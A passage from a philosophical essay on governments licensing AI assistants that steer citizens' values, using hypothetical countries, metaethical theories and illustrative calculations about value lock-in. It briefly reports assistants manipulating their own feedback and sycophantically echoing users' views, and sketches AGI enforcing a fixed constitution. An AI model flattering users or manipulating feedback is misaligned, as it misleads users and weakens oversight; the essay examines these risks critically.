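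### The freedom to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends toleration without relying on relativism. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he likens a free society to a group of islands, where communities tolerate one another even if some are illiberal. He thinks it is especially important that nobody has to act against their conscience. In his view, outsiders shouldn't force their idea of justice on a community, but its members must be free to leave.

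This seems to avoid the question of whose values count as A's. If a woman could leave A and chooses to stay, she has at least put up with its rules. But Kukathas was mainly concerned with communities and associations within a larger society, and people who leave them can join that society. Someone leaving A needs another country to let her in. His argument also gives little support to A's ministry, since he doesn't think a state should try to make its people share one set of values.

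The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in 2002 that the people whom a community treats worst are often the least able to leave it. Girls in strict communities may get less schooling, marry young and find it almost unthinkable to break with their families. Kukathas accepts that people can lose a great deal by leaving, but he denies that this makes them unfree to leave. Even if he is right about the word "free", a woman's staying is weak evidence that she finds the rules acceptable if leaving would mean abandoning a sick father. Steering makes the evidence weaker still, because what she knows about life in B may come from an assistant chosen by a government that wants her to stay. The option of leaving also doesn't help the hens, because they can't leave.

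Emigration also changes the country that people leave. In A, 75 of every 100 adults accept obedience. If 10 of the 25 who reject it emigrate, support rises to 83% (75 of 90), even though nobody has changed their mind. Dissenters who are too poor to leave, or who have parents to look after, then have fewer allies. So freedom to leave can widen the gap between A and B and make it harder to reform A's customs from within.

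People could also be free to leave the assistant without leaving the country. If the woman could consult a foreign or independent assistant, she could escape much of the steering and still live near her father. This would be far easier on her than emigrating, but the government would have to give up its control over which assistants people can use.

### Is national control polycentric?

If A and B license different assistants, the world has two centres of authority over AI's values instead of one. But Leibo and colleagues also want authority spread out within each country. They give regulators a role and accept that society may limit what communities can customise. A government could follow their approach by banning assistants that help people plan violence, while letting families and congregations choose the advice their assistants give about parents.

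A's government goes much further by deciding which values every assistant promotes, so users and developers have no say on the questions that divide them. A's assistants might know a great deal about local customs, which would satisfy the principle of contextual grounding, but communities couldn't adapt the assistants. Continual adaptation would be difficult too. If assistants teach people to value obedience and then learn from those people's approval, they are partly learning from their own influence. Leibo and colleagues recognise that powerful AI could manipulate the feedback it receives, and recommend decentralised feedback that is hard to manipulate. A government that controls every licensed assistant could prevent feedback from being decentralised.

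Existing rules are less extreme than A's. China's core socialist values are broad enough to leave developers and users some room, and the American procurement rules let users ask for partisan answers, which is a kind of customisation.

Letting users choose their own assistants wouldn't be enough to manage conflict either. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that assistants trained on people's ratings tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Such an assistant may express many different views across its users while each user hears only their own. In a small test on contested moral and political values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view, and both scored poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons. If the woman and her father consulted assistants like this, each might hear that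 they were right. They would probably get on better if her assistant explained why he feels abandoned and his explained why she wants the job. A's government could require assistants to do this without telling either of them what to decide.

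## Anti-realist reasons to object to divergence

Even if there are no moral facts, people can have reasons to object when the moral views of A and B diverge. Relativists may have reasons to tolerate another society's customs, but expressivists, subjectivists, constructivists and error theorists can all object to the cages in A, on different grounds. However, none of them can make one complaint that realists can make, which is that a government is leading people away from a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks.

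### Condemning cruelty across a border

When an expressivist in B says it is wrong to cage hens, she expresses disapproval of caging them anywhere, and a hen in A suffers just as much as a hen in B. So she condemns caging hens in A too.

She can even say that cages would still be wrong if everyone approved of them. Simon Blackburn, an English philosopher, calls his version of expressivism "quasi-realism" because he thinks expressivists can earn the right to talk much as realists do. Suppose someone asks her whether it would be fine to cage hens if A's government persuaded the whole world that it was. Blackburn would treat this as a moral question that she has to answer from her own moral outlook. She would answer no, because she objects to what cages do to hens, and they would do the same if everyone approved of them.

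Gibbard compares moral judgments to plans, and his view allows the same result. Someone can plan for what to do if she were a farmer in A who had grown up with A's assistants and didn't care about hens. If she rules out cages even for that case, she thinks the farmer ought not to use them, whatever he thinks.

Expressivists don't have to count every strong feeling as a moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of view as one on which passions become moral judgments when people make them stable, coherent and shared with others. Someone who condemns A's cages but buys eggs from caged hens on holiday still has to make her attitudes more coherent.

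A farmer in A can use the same reasoning to condemn B for making poor families pay more for eggs. We can't use expressivism to decide which of them to side with, because that is a moral question too. It also doesn't give anyone a reason to object to divergence in general. An expressivist who likes a world with many customs may be glad that A and B treat parents differently.

### Gains and losses by one person's preferences

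Forethought describes the simplest kind of subjectivism as the view that one outcome is morally better than another if and only if you prefer it. A father in A might want grown children everywhere to obey their parents. Support for obedience in B falls by 25 percentage points over the twenty years, so by his standard B has changed for the worse.

But support in A rises by just as much, which he counts as a gain. If the two countries are the same size and he cares equally about both, the gain and the loss cancel out. So he objects to what happened in B but not to the divergence as a whole, unless he has some further preference. For example, he might care more about B because his grandchildren live there, or he might dislike having less and less in common with them.

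Simple subjectivism has a problem when steering changes the preferences used to judge it. Suppose a shopper in A cares about hens in year 1, and by year 15 his assistant has talked him out of it. His change of mind was a loss by his year-1 preferences but an improvement by his year-15 preferences, and the theory gives no way to choose between the two verdicts. A government could therefore make its policy good by its population's standards just by succeeding in changing those standards.

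### What follows from a person's own values

Constructivists can say more about the shopper because they ask what follows from his values as a whole. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo quotes Street's test, which requires a person's judgment about a reason to withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons.

In year 15, the shopper says that a hen's pain gives him no reason to pay more for eggs. Suppose he still thinks that a stray cat's pain is in itself a reason to help it. Unless he can point to a difference between cats and hens that matters by his own standards, his judgment about hens doesn't survive scrutiny, and he has a reason to pay more, whatever his assistant tells him. A government that changes people's minds about one thing but leaves their other values alone may therefore leave them mistaken by their own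 standards.

A more thorough government could avoid this by teaching people that only human pain matters. If it made everyone in A perfectly consistent, they would be like Street's coherent Caligula, and on her view they would have no reason to free the hens. Street thinks people have similar reasons only because they happen to start from similar values and live in similar circumstances. Steering can remove those similarities. People in B who care about hens therefore have a reason to object to the divergence itself, because it may leave them unable to argue with people in A from shared values, as they once could have.

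Street can't object that A's government chose its values without regard to moral truth. Her best-known argument against realism is that natural selection strongly influenced our values, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had pushed us towards independent moral truths. She avoids the coincidence by denying that such truths exist. On her view, then, a value is no worse for coming from a ministry than for coming from evolution, unless that follows from what people themselves value. Many people value making up their own minds. If the woman with the job offer does, she has a reason, by her own standards, to distrust an assistant that hid the arguments for leaving.

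The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics also doubt that Street can explain moral improvement. Someone in B who started to care about hens in year 10 may want to say that she always had a reason to pay more but failed to see it. If nothing in her earlier values supported that reason, Street seems unable to agree. People in B could then say that they like their new values, but they couldn't call the change a discovery.

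Other constructivists reach different conclusions. As Walden explains, Kantians like Korsgaard think that specific duties and prohibitions follow from every practical point of view, so they can object to deceptive steering in both countries, even if nobody there minds it. Street herself has more recently explored an ethics of compassion, drawing on Buddhism. Everyone faces the problem of losing what they are attached to, and she suggests that compassion might be the best solution. If so, people in A and B would have the same reason to be compassionate, however their governments had steered them. Her critics reply that this requires people to adopt a standpoint so impersonal that they may not recognise it as their own.

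James Lenman, who combines constructivism with expressivism, thinks communities rule out things like torture for fun by deliberating together over time. He regards Caligula as a sign of political collapse rather than poor reflection. This view could support an objection to separating A and B, at least if they used to deliberate together. If people in A talk only to assistants that agree with their government, they lose some of the people who might have told them they were going wrong.

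### Can an error theorist mind?

An error theorist can't call the change in A morally harmful, but if she hates the cages, she still has a motive to act. She can give money to people trying to get rid of them.

*If nothing matters* (Kahane 2017) describes a position that makes this answer look too easy. The English philosopher R. M. Hare once had a Swiss guest who was in despair because he had decided that nothing matters. Hare thought the guest was confused, because to say that something matters is to express concern about it, and the guest was concerned about plenty of things. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought Hare was wrong about what "matters" means. In his view, the guest was mistaken about the world, because suffering matters objectively.

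Kahane describes a third possibility, which he credits to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Realists may be right that "matters" means "matters objectively", and anti-realists may be right that nothing matters objectively. In that case nothing matters at all, and it is irrelevant that some things matter *to us*.

This means the error theorist can't defend her donations by saying that hens matter. But she can want them out of cages without believing that they matter, just as she can want a drink without believing that her thirst matters. Her main difficulty is with someone who doesn't share her feelings. She can tell him facts about cages that might change how he feels, but if he still doesn't care, she has no grounds for calling him mistaken. She may do better to talk about things they both want to avoid, such as a trade war between A and B.

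### Would people agree if governments left them alone?

An anti-realist might also object that steering prevents people from reaching an agreement they would otherwise have reached. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to doubt that they would have reached one. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If there are no moral facts, there is no objectively correct way to reflect on morality either, so people will reflect in whatever way they prefer.
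2. Someone who reflects on morality has to settle a great many open questions, which the essay calls "free parameters".
3. People start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways, and there is nothing else to make them settle these questions in the same way.
4. So it would be very surprising if they all ended up with exactly the same moral view.

Suppose a person from A and a person from B both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering. They still have to decide what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce happiness most efficiently. There may be many kinds of experience that nobody has ever had, and if anti-realism is true, nothing about those experiences shows how valuable they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think shared human preferences will lead to agreement, because the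 two people would have to pick the same option out of an astronomically large number.

The two utilitarians also have to choose how to reflect. One may trust her intuitions about particular cases, while the other gives them up whenever they conflict with a simple theory. They may also differ in how far they are willing to move from their original views.

People agree about many things now, but this may not last. Nearly everyone wants good health, partly because it helps with almost any other goal. So someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both want more hospitals. But better technology would let them pursue their different goals much further. The first might design lives of unbroken bliss with hardly any desires to satisfy, and the second might think those lives barely worth having.

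Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If they walk a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

The essay doesn't quantify how reflection drives people apart, but we can work out a simple case. Suppose each person takes steps of equal length in random directions. After *n* steps each, the gap between them is the combined result of 2*n* random steps. These partly cancel out, so the typical gap is only √(2*n*) steps. After 100 steps each, they are typically √200, or about 14, steps apart. After 10,000 steps each, they are typically about 141 steps apart, so a hundred times as much reflection makes the gap ten times as wide.

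The gap keeps growing only because nothing draws the two people back together. If each of them also moves a tenth of the way back towards a shared point at every step, the typical gap levels off at a distance of about 3 steps, however long they walk. The shared point could represent human nature, or facts that anyone can check.

Now suppose the governments replace the shared point with two points 20 steps apart, one for each country. In the long run, a person from A and a person from B will typically be about 20 steps apart, but two people from the same country will still be only about 3 steps apart. Without any pull, two people would typically be about 20 steps apart after 200 steps, whether or not they came from the same country. Free reflection could therefore produce more disagreement than steering, but it wouldn't divide people neatly into blocs.

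Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument seems strong on the question of whether people would agree on every detail of the best possible future. It is much weaker for the choices facing A and B, which require far less agreement. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of bliss can both vote to ban cages if they both think hens suffer in them. Free reflection might therefore bring most people to the same view about cages even if it doesn't bring everyone to the same moral view.

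The argument also has an uncomfortable implication. If you can't expect other people to come round to your values by reflecting, you may be tempted to gain power and spread your values yourself. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this and don't think it is the main lesson. One of their reasons is that an ordinary person has very little power to begin with. In their example, someone with a billionth of the world's power who managed to increase it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future, by her own standards, by only about one part in a million. They think she could do more good by acting as though people might converge after all. But a government has much more than a billionth of the world's power, so this reason is less likely to persuade A's ministry. (Blocs with different values might also bargain with each other, which would make steering less tempting.)

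### Several places where reflection could stop

People's moral views might eventually settle, unlike a random walk. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible, judged by that position's own standards. If there are several endpoints, people could reason well indefinitely and still end up with different values.

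The essay uses an example from Chinese philosophy. It is coherent to think that human nature is bad and traditional rites improve it, or that human nature is good and the rites only get in the way. The essay calls the first view Confucian and the second Taoist, though real Taoism is more complicated. The other two combinations are less stable. If people are bad and no rites or advice could make them better, it is unclear what it means to call them bad. If people are good, it is unclear why they should follow the rites when the rites conflict with their nature.

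Science might eventually show that one of the coherent views is wrong about human nature. But if one person cares most about perfection and the other about self-expression, each could become superintelligent, look at the world again and decide not to change. Country A's rules about obedience are a bit like the Confucian view, and Country B's respect for a daughter's own plans is a bit like the Taoist one, so learning more facts might not lead the two countries to agree.

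The best reply is that practical success may rule out most of the possible endpoints, because people who are paying attention drop policies that fail. The essay mentions the Chinese government advising Cuba to adopt market reforms. If enough of morality depends on which policies work, every society might end up in nearly the same place, with only trivial differences like the colours of their flags.

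However, the author doubts that practical success will leave only one endpoint. Some people who most want to reduce suffering may consistently conclude that no life at all would be better, while others may consistently conclude that the universe should be full of happy life. Practical success also does little to protect the hens, since A's cages produce cheap eggs. And people can keep a mistaken view despite its failures if the view has also damaged their ability to correct it. If A's assistants blame every failure of obedience on too little obedience, A's view may look like an endpoint only because people can't get out of it.

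Even if there are several endpoints, A and B might be heading for the same one. The essay suggests that American and Chinese society could develop AI that leads to the same endpoint, while Nazi society would have reached a different one. But the author guesses that we are near the dividing lines between endpoints. If so, a little steering now could change which endpoint a society reaches.

### When steering corrupts reflection

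Under idealised subjectivism, people have a more personal complaint against steering. What is good for the shopper in A is what he would favour after reflecting well, so neither his year-1 view nor his year-15 view determines what is good for him. His government can harm him by corrupting the views he starts from, for example by ensuring that he grows up never feeling sorry for an animal. It can also corrupt his reflection, for example by hiding arguments from him or making him ashamed of his doubts.

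The easiest cases involve false beliefs. Suppose the shopper stopped caring about hens because his assistant told him that they hardly feel pain, and he would care again if he knew the truth. Then the assistant has led him away from what is good by his own standard.

Other influences are much harder to judge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to idealised subjectivism but finds serious problems with it, imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her has to decide whether reflecting well includes reading it. The novel looks like brainwashing to her now, but after reading it she would think that it had shown her a better way to live. A realist could say that one of these views is correct because one of the two outlooks is true. An idealised subjectivist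 can't say this, because what is good for the altruist is supposed to depend on how her reflection turns out.

Perhaps an influence corrupts people if it could have convinced them of anything. If A's assistants could talk the same person into obedience one year and independence the next, we would have good reason to distrust the assistants. But people also grow attached to whatever town and family they grow up in, and most of us don't regard that as corruption.

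Giving people more information may not help either. Carlsmith thinks a version of you who had taken in all the facts would need such an enormous mind that you might find its values alien. The order in which people learn things could also matter. Someone who first hears from lonely fathers may end up with different values from someone who first hears from daughters who gave up their work, even if both eventually hear every story.

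Letting the shopper decide what counts as good reflection has problems. He may be undecided about that too, or he may prefer a kind of reflection that excludes inconvenient facts. Asking how he would want to reflect if he were already reflecting well is circular. Letting him decide would also be easy to abuse, because anyone who can brainwash him can probably also convince him that the brainwashing showed him the truth.

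Carlsmith concludes that people may partly have to choose their values, because there may be no fixed answer for them to discover. But he still thinks there are limits, and is confident that hardly any plausible idealised version of himself would want to torture cats. Idealised subjectivists can likewise call some steering corrupt even if they can't say exactly where corruption begins.

### Would people endorse the influence?

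One practical test, still only a working proposal, is whether the people a government steers would endorse its influence if someone explained it. The explanation should cover who chose the assistant and why, what the assistant leaves out, and how it tends to change people's views.

Researchers should ask people whether they approve of the steering before it starts as well as afterwards, because successful steering may make them approve of it. If A introduces its assistants one province at a time, people in provinces that don't have them yet can give the "before" answer. People who have already used the assistants should spend some time with other assistants before giving the "after" answer.

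| Before the steering | After the steering | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse it | Endorse it | Little sign that it harms the people steered |
| Reject it | Reject it | It harms them by their own standards |
| Endorse it | Reject it | They agreed to something they came to regret, and should be able to stop it |
| Reject it | Endorse it | Unclear: they may have learned something, or the manipulation may have worked |

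Suppose the woman with the job offer learns that her government chose her assistant partly to save money on pensions, and that the assistant never mentions daughters who moved away and stayed close to their fathers. If she says she wants to hear about those daughters before deciding, she doesn't endorse the influence. But if an assistant reminded her to phone her father every Sunday and said openly that the government wants people to keep in touch with their parents, she might be happy to keep the reminders even if she found them annoying.

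The last row of the table is Carlsmith's novel again, and the test alone can't settle that case. It helps to see what happens to the new view once people learn why the ministry promoted it. If many people then stop believing in obedience, their belief depended on not knowing. If they still believe in it after hearing the best arguments against it, we have less reason to think that the steering corrupted them, though we can't rule it out.

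Some influences may also be too hard to explain. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters. People who don't know how companies train AI models might endorse or reject an assistant without really understanding what it does to them.

The test also covers only the people whose views the government is changing. Egg farmers in A might fully understand what an assistant that never mentions hens' suffering does, and endorse it both before and after using it. Under idealised subjectivism, the assistant might not harm the farmers. But the hens would still be in cages, and the expressivist in B would still condemn the assistant.

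## Working out whether divergence insures against a worldwide moral mistake

Anyone who admits she might be wrong about hens has another reason to want more than one bloc, much like the reason people spread their savings over several companies. If animal suffering does matter and A's values ruled everywhere, every farmed hen on Earth might be in a cage, with nobody left to object. Some hens would be free if A's values ruled only part of the world, and people elsewhere could still point out the mistake.

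Divergence offers some insurance against a worldwide moral mistake. Having several blocs makes it more likely that at least one has the right values, but it doesn't by itself make any particular person or hen more likely to live under those values. Most of the benefit comes later, if blocs correct one another, which steering tends to hinder.

### MacAskill's case for an exploratory world

The philosopher William MacAskill is probably the best-known defender of keeping the world's moral options open. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he warns against "value lock-in". Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes a definition on which lock-in can involve "a single value system, or set of value systems". MacAskill thinks people today are probably making serious moral mistakes. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said we shouldn't lock in Western values, and that the right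 values should guide the future rather than whichever ones happened to win.

MacAskill therefore wants a "morally exploratory" world, in which countries try different political arrangements and people can speak freely and move between countries fairly easily. He suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can find its way to a very good future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. It would probably have room for many moral views, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Gaus (2018) similarly sees moral diversity as a means for free societies to discover better ways of living.

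Two steered blocs don't make this kind of world. A and B have different values, but neither government encourages anyone to explore. According to *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), the only political experiment MacAskill mentions approvingly is the charter cities that Deng Xiaoping set up within China. That example is on a smaller scale than a bloc, and a country can have a good deal of variety inside its own borders.

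Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that wanting a plurality of values is different from accepting that people deeply disagree. Accepting deep disagreement means tolerating people who are closed-minded and don't want to take moral risks. Many families in A may believe in obedience and not want to be part of an experiment. They might resent hearing that their way of life is useful mainly in case B is wrong.

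### What five blocs buy

Suppose the world consists of five equally large blocs, and each bloc's set of values has a 20% chance of being right. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that whether one bloc is right has no bearing on whether another is. (All the inputs here and below are illustrative. Nobody has measured anything like them.)

The chance that all five blocs are wrong is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So there is about a 67% chance that at least one is right, compared with 20% if a single set of values prevails everywhere.

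With five blocs, the expected share of the world with the right values is 20%, the same as with a single set, because on average one bloc in five is right. We therefore can't conclude that five blocs are more than three times as good. The most likely outcome is that exactly one bloc is right, which leaves four-fifths of the world wrong. Having five blocs makes it less likely that everybody is wrong, but also less likely that everybody is right.

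Whether that is an improvement depends on how much good it does for only part of the world to have the right values. We can score a world in which everyone has the right values as 1 and a world in which nobody does as 0.

- If value rises in proportion to the share, five blocs and a single set both score 0.20 on average.
- If value rises with the square root of the share, one right bloc in five already achieves about 45% of the possible value. Five blocs score 0.36, against 0.20 for a single set.
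- If value rises with the square of the share, one right bloc in five achieves only 4% of the possible value. Five blocs score 0.07, against 0.20.

The hen example is closest to the first case. When B opens its cages, A's hens are no better off, so someone who only wants as few caged hens as possible, on average, gains nothing from spreading the risk. She would prefer five blocs only if she especially wanted to avoid every hen being in a cage.

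Trade between blocs could make the square root more realistic. MacAskill suggests that people may not need to agree on values, because a compromise could give everyone most of what they want. Suppose it would cost A's egg buyers $1 billion a year to do without cages, and people in B would pay $3 billion a year to get A's hens out of them. If B pays A $2 billion a year, both countries are better off by their own standards, and B has protected hens outside its borders. But the prospect of payment could also lead A to threaten to build more cages unless B paid it not to.

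The square is more realistic when success requires nearly everyone to take part. If the right values forbid an extremely dangerous weapon, one bloc's restraint may achieve very little if the other four keep building it.

### Adding the chance to learn

The calculation so far assumes that no bloc ever changes its values. Suppose instead that once any bloc holds the right values, there is a 50% chance that every bloc eventually adopts them. If the right values would spread, the whole world ends up with them whenever at least one bloc starts with them, which happens 67% of the time. If they wouldn't, the expected share stays at 20%. Averaging the two cases gives an expected share of about 44%.

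Divergence now has a clear advantage, even if value rises in proportion to the share. It would lose that advantage only if it destroyed more than about 54% of all value, through war or otherwise, because a loss of that size would cut the total from 44% to 20%.

On the same figures, a single set of values would do as well as the five blocs if it had a 44% chance of being right rather than 20%. Someone who thinks the whole world could reason together freely, and raise the chance above 44% by doing so, should prefer that to separate blocs. But someone who expects a dictator to impose the single set should put its chance below 20%. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues that the people most likely to become dictator of the world are also more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument.

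Each bloc's starting chance of being right also matters. If that chance were 60%, divergence would be worth having only if it destroyed less than about 25% of all value, but if it were 5%, divergence would be worth having even if it destroyed up to about 64%. So people who are less sure that anyone has the right values have more reason to want several blocs, provided the blocs can learn. MacAskill is quite pessimistic about this, and expects that, if humanity survives, the future will be less than a tenth as good as it could have been.

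The calculation generously assumes that right values can spread and wrong ones can't. If all five blocs instead copied one bloc chosen at random, the expected share would go back to 20%. Learning helps only if a bloc with better values is more likely to persuade the others, which requires honest reporting and people who are free to copy what worked elsewhere.

### When the blocs make the same mistakes

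Five governments could license five different assistants and still have far fewer than five independent chances of being right. If the blocs' values are so closely related that they amount to only two independent sets, the chance that at least one is right falls from 67% to 36%. With the same 50% chance of learning, the expected share is 28%, and divergence is worth having only if the loss it causes is less than about 29% of all value.

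Shared training data could have this effect, since models trained on much the same text already give similar answers to many social questions. The mistakes that blocs share are also the hardest to notice. A and B disagree about hens, so people in each country know that the question is open. But that disagreement doesn't protect them from a shared mistake about fish. If both countries' assistants were trained on text whose writers hardly ever thought about fish, both might ignore the suffering of fish, and nobody in either country would hear a different view.

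People can also come to share a mistake by talking to the same model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that a language model picks up its users' beliefs, repeats those beliefs back to them, and then learns from the users again. They begin with a mathematical model, in which people are trying to estimate some unknown quantity:

1. Each person regularly makes their own measurement, which is right on average but contains random error.
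2. Everyone tells the AI what they now believe, and the AI combines these beliefs into one estimate.
3. The AI announces its estimate, and each person uses it to adjust their own belief.
4. They repeat this indefinitely.

People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. They then tell the AI their updated beliefs and count that evidence again.

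The long-run outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is no more than 1, everyone eventually reaches the right answer. If it is more than 1, the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1.

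In this model, splitting people into groups can help them avoid a wrong answer. Suppose both kinds of trust are 0.12. With 100 people and one AI, the product is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.44, so they settle on a wrong answer. If they divide into five groups of 20, each with its own AI, the product for each group is 0.29, and all five groups reach the right answer.

This probably wouldn't help A and B much. Each has millions of people, so dividing the world into five would leave the product far above 1 unless trust was very low. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, so a large population doesn't guarantee lock-in. Above the threshold, separate blocs would probably settle on different wrong answers. An outsider could tell from their disagreement that something had gone wrong, but people inside each bloc would be very confident in their own answer.

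The mathematics also assumes that people keep making measurements that are right on average. A daughter in A learns something about obedience by living with it, but few people in A see inside a hen shed, and it is unclear what would count as measuring whether a hen's pain matters. If A's ministry fixed the assistant's values so that it learned nothing from its users, this loop would stop, but everyone would hear the ministry's view instead.

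Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 AI agents standing in for people. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether a falling population would be good for future generations. In each round they consulted another AI that they took to be an expert, but it was really summarising the agents' own views. On all four topics, the agents ended up clustered near one end of the range of opinion. This shows how the loop could work, but the agents weren't people, and the researchers told them how much to trust the expert.

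To get evidence about real people, the researchers analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, after allowing for other differences, updates seemed to reduce variety on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two.

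The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. It is also indirect evidence about values, because people could write about a narrower range of topics and still disagree about them just as much. So we have a plausible account of how one widely used model could entrench its users' mistakes, and weak signs of lost variety, but no demonstration that anyone's moral views have locked in.

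### When each bloc locks in its own values

MacAskill's definition of lock-in covers a set of value systems as well as a single one, so five blocs that each made their values permanent would count as lock-in. There would still be a 67% chance that at least one was right, but the expected share would stay at 20% permanently.

In the past, something always changed even the most entrenched values. Rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, other countries invaded, or a new invention upset everything. Forethought describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, might remove these causes of change. A government that wanted to preserve a constitution could:

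1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give that AGI control over the police and the army, which might by then consist largely of robots;
3. keep copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted away from its goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution meant. A's ministry could write a duty to obey parents into such a constitution, and no later government could quietly reinterpret it. The country could do this without controlling the world, as long as it could hold its own territory.

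Rulers might also live indefinitely or leave behind digital copies of themselves. Governments might choose the values of the next generation, particularly if most new minds are AIs. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones take over, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work in the same way. If A could design its next generation to believe in obedience, there might be no young people to question it. Individuals might also learn to alter their own minds to make their favourite beliefs unshakeable.

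If new weapons made territory much easier to defend than to attack, several blocs could persist side by side. That would be good for peace, but the values each bloc held at that point might then last indefinitely.

A government wouldn't need all this technology at once. If it could secure its position for ten years, it might use that time to find a way to hold on for another 20, and use those 20 to find a way to hold on for 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So A could pass the point of no return well before anyone knew how to make its values permanent.

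The economist Robin Hanson doubts much of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, companies and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values a great deal. Software can also last forever, but people keep changing it, and it tends to decay. He thinks MacAskill hasn't shown how anyone could keep an AI's values fixed and also take over the world.

Hanson's doubts are reasonable, since the plan depends on controlling what an AGI wants for a very long time. But barriers much weaker than permanent lock-in would still remove most of the insurance's value. If A and B block each other's assistants and teach people to distrust foreign ideas, the chance of learning may fall from 50% to, say, 10%. The table shows how much this matters, assuming value rises in proportion to the share of the world with the right values.

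| Arrangement | Chance that right values spread to every bloc | Expected share with right values | Divergence is worth having if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of values everywhere | Does not apply | 20% | Does not apply |
| Five independent blocs | 50% | 44% | 54% of all value |
| Five independent blocs | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| Five blocs that amount to two | 50% | 28% | 29% |
| Five blocs that amount to two | 10% | 22% | 7% |

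It is also hard for A and B to stay independent while learning from each other, because the contact that lets them correct each other can also spread mistakes between them. Countries might do best to form their views somewhat separately and then compare them, which would require both governments to open up at the right time.

They would be more likely to do so if they had set a date in advance. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. For example, A's licences and its ban on foreign assistants could lapse unless the government renewed them.

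### Does competition between cultures pick the right one?

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson gives his own reason for wanting more than one culture. Three hundred years ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. When one adopted harmful customs, war, famine or disease soon destroyed it and its neighbours took its place. Nation states later merged these cultures into a few hundred, and now the world's elites share one. Activists change its norms quickly, and cultures rarely die, so little weeds out bad changes. Hanson calls this "cultural drift" and thinks falling birth rates are its clearest sign.

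He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, might take over within a few centuries. On this view, a single worldwide culture is dangerous because, if it fails, everyone who depends on it suffers at the same time.

Parts of Hanson's argument are doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay, finds the prediction about innovation the weakest part. The economist whose work Hanson relies on says his results "are not a forecast", and advanced AI might replace the missing inventors. Surveys also show that countries' values have grown further apart, which seems to conflict with the idea of a single world culture, though Hanson is mainly talking about elites.

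Even if Hanson is right, A and B are not much of a remedy. He thinks dividing the world into many small, insular groups might help, though it would greatly reduce innovation. Two or five large blocs are far fewer, and each government may eliminate variety within its borders. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes how thoroughly the French state suppressed regional languages, and adds that most attempts by national governments to engineer a culture have failed, often with terrifying results.

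A deeper problem with using Hanson's argument as insurance against moral mistakes is that selection favours whatever spreads, which may not be what is good. Suppose A and B start out the same size, and A's population grows 1% a year faster because parents there press their children to have children of their own. After a century, A would have about 73% of the two countries' people. This would happen whether or not obedience is a duty, and it wouldn't help settle any moral question about hens. MacAskill likewise says that higher fertility or faster economic growth doesn't show that a society is morally superior.

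*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem, since selection is working as it should if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children. Hanson replies in the comments that people would lose things they value about their own culture, as Romans who liked Roman culture did when Christianity took over. This is a good reason for people in B to care whether B survives, but it gives every culture the same reason to protect itself, including cultures with terrible values.

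Hanson could fairly say that good values are no use if the people who hold them die out. A bloc must survive to teach the others anything, though its survival doesn't show that it is right. Selection could also sometimes favour better values. Sauer argues that cultural evolution can push societies towards moral improvement when they have the right institutions. This might protect daughters in A if A was losing its most talented women to B and had to relax its rules to keep them. Unless B refused to buy A's eggs, it is harder to see what institution would reward A for treating its hens better.

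### War, racing and victory by the strongest

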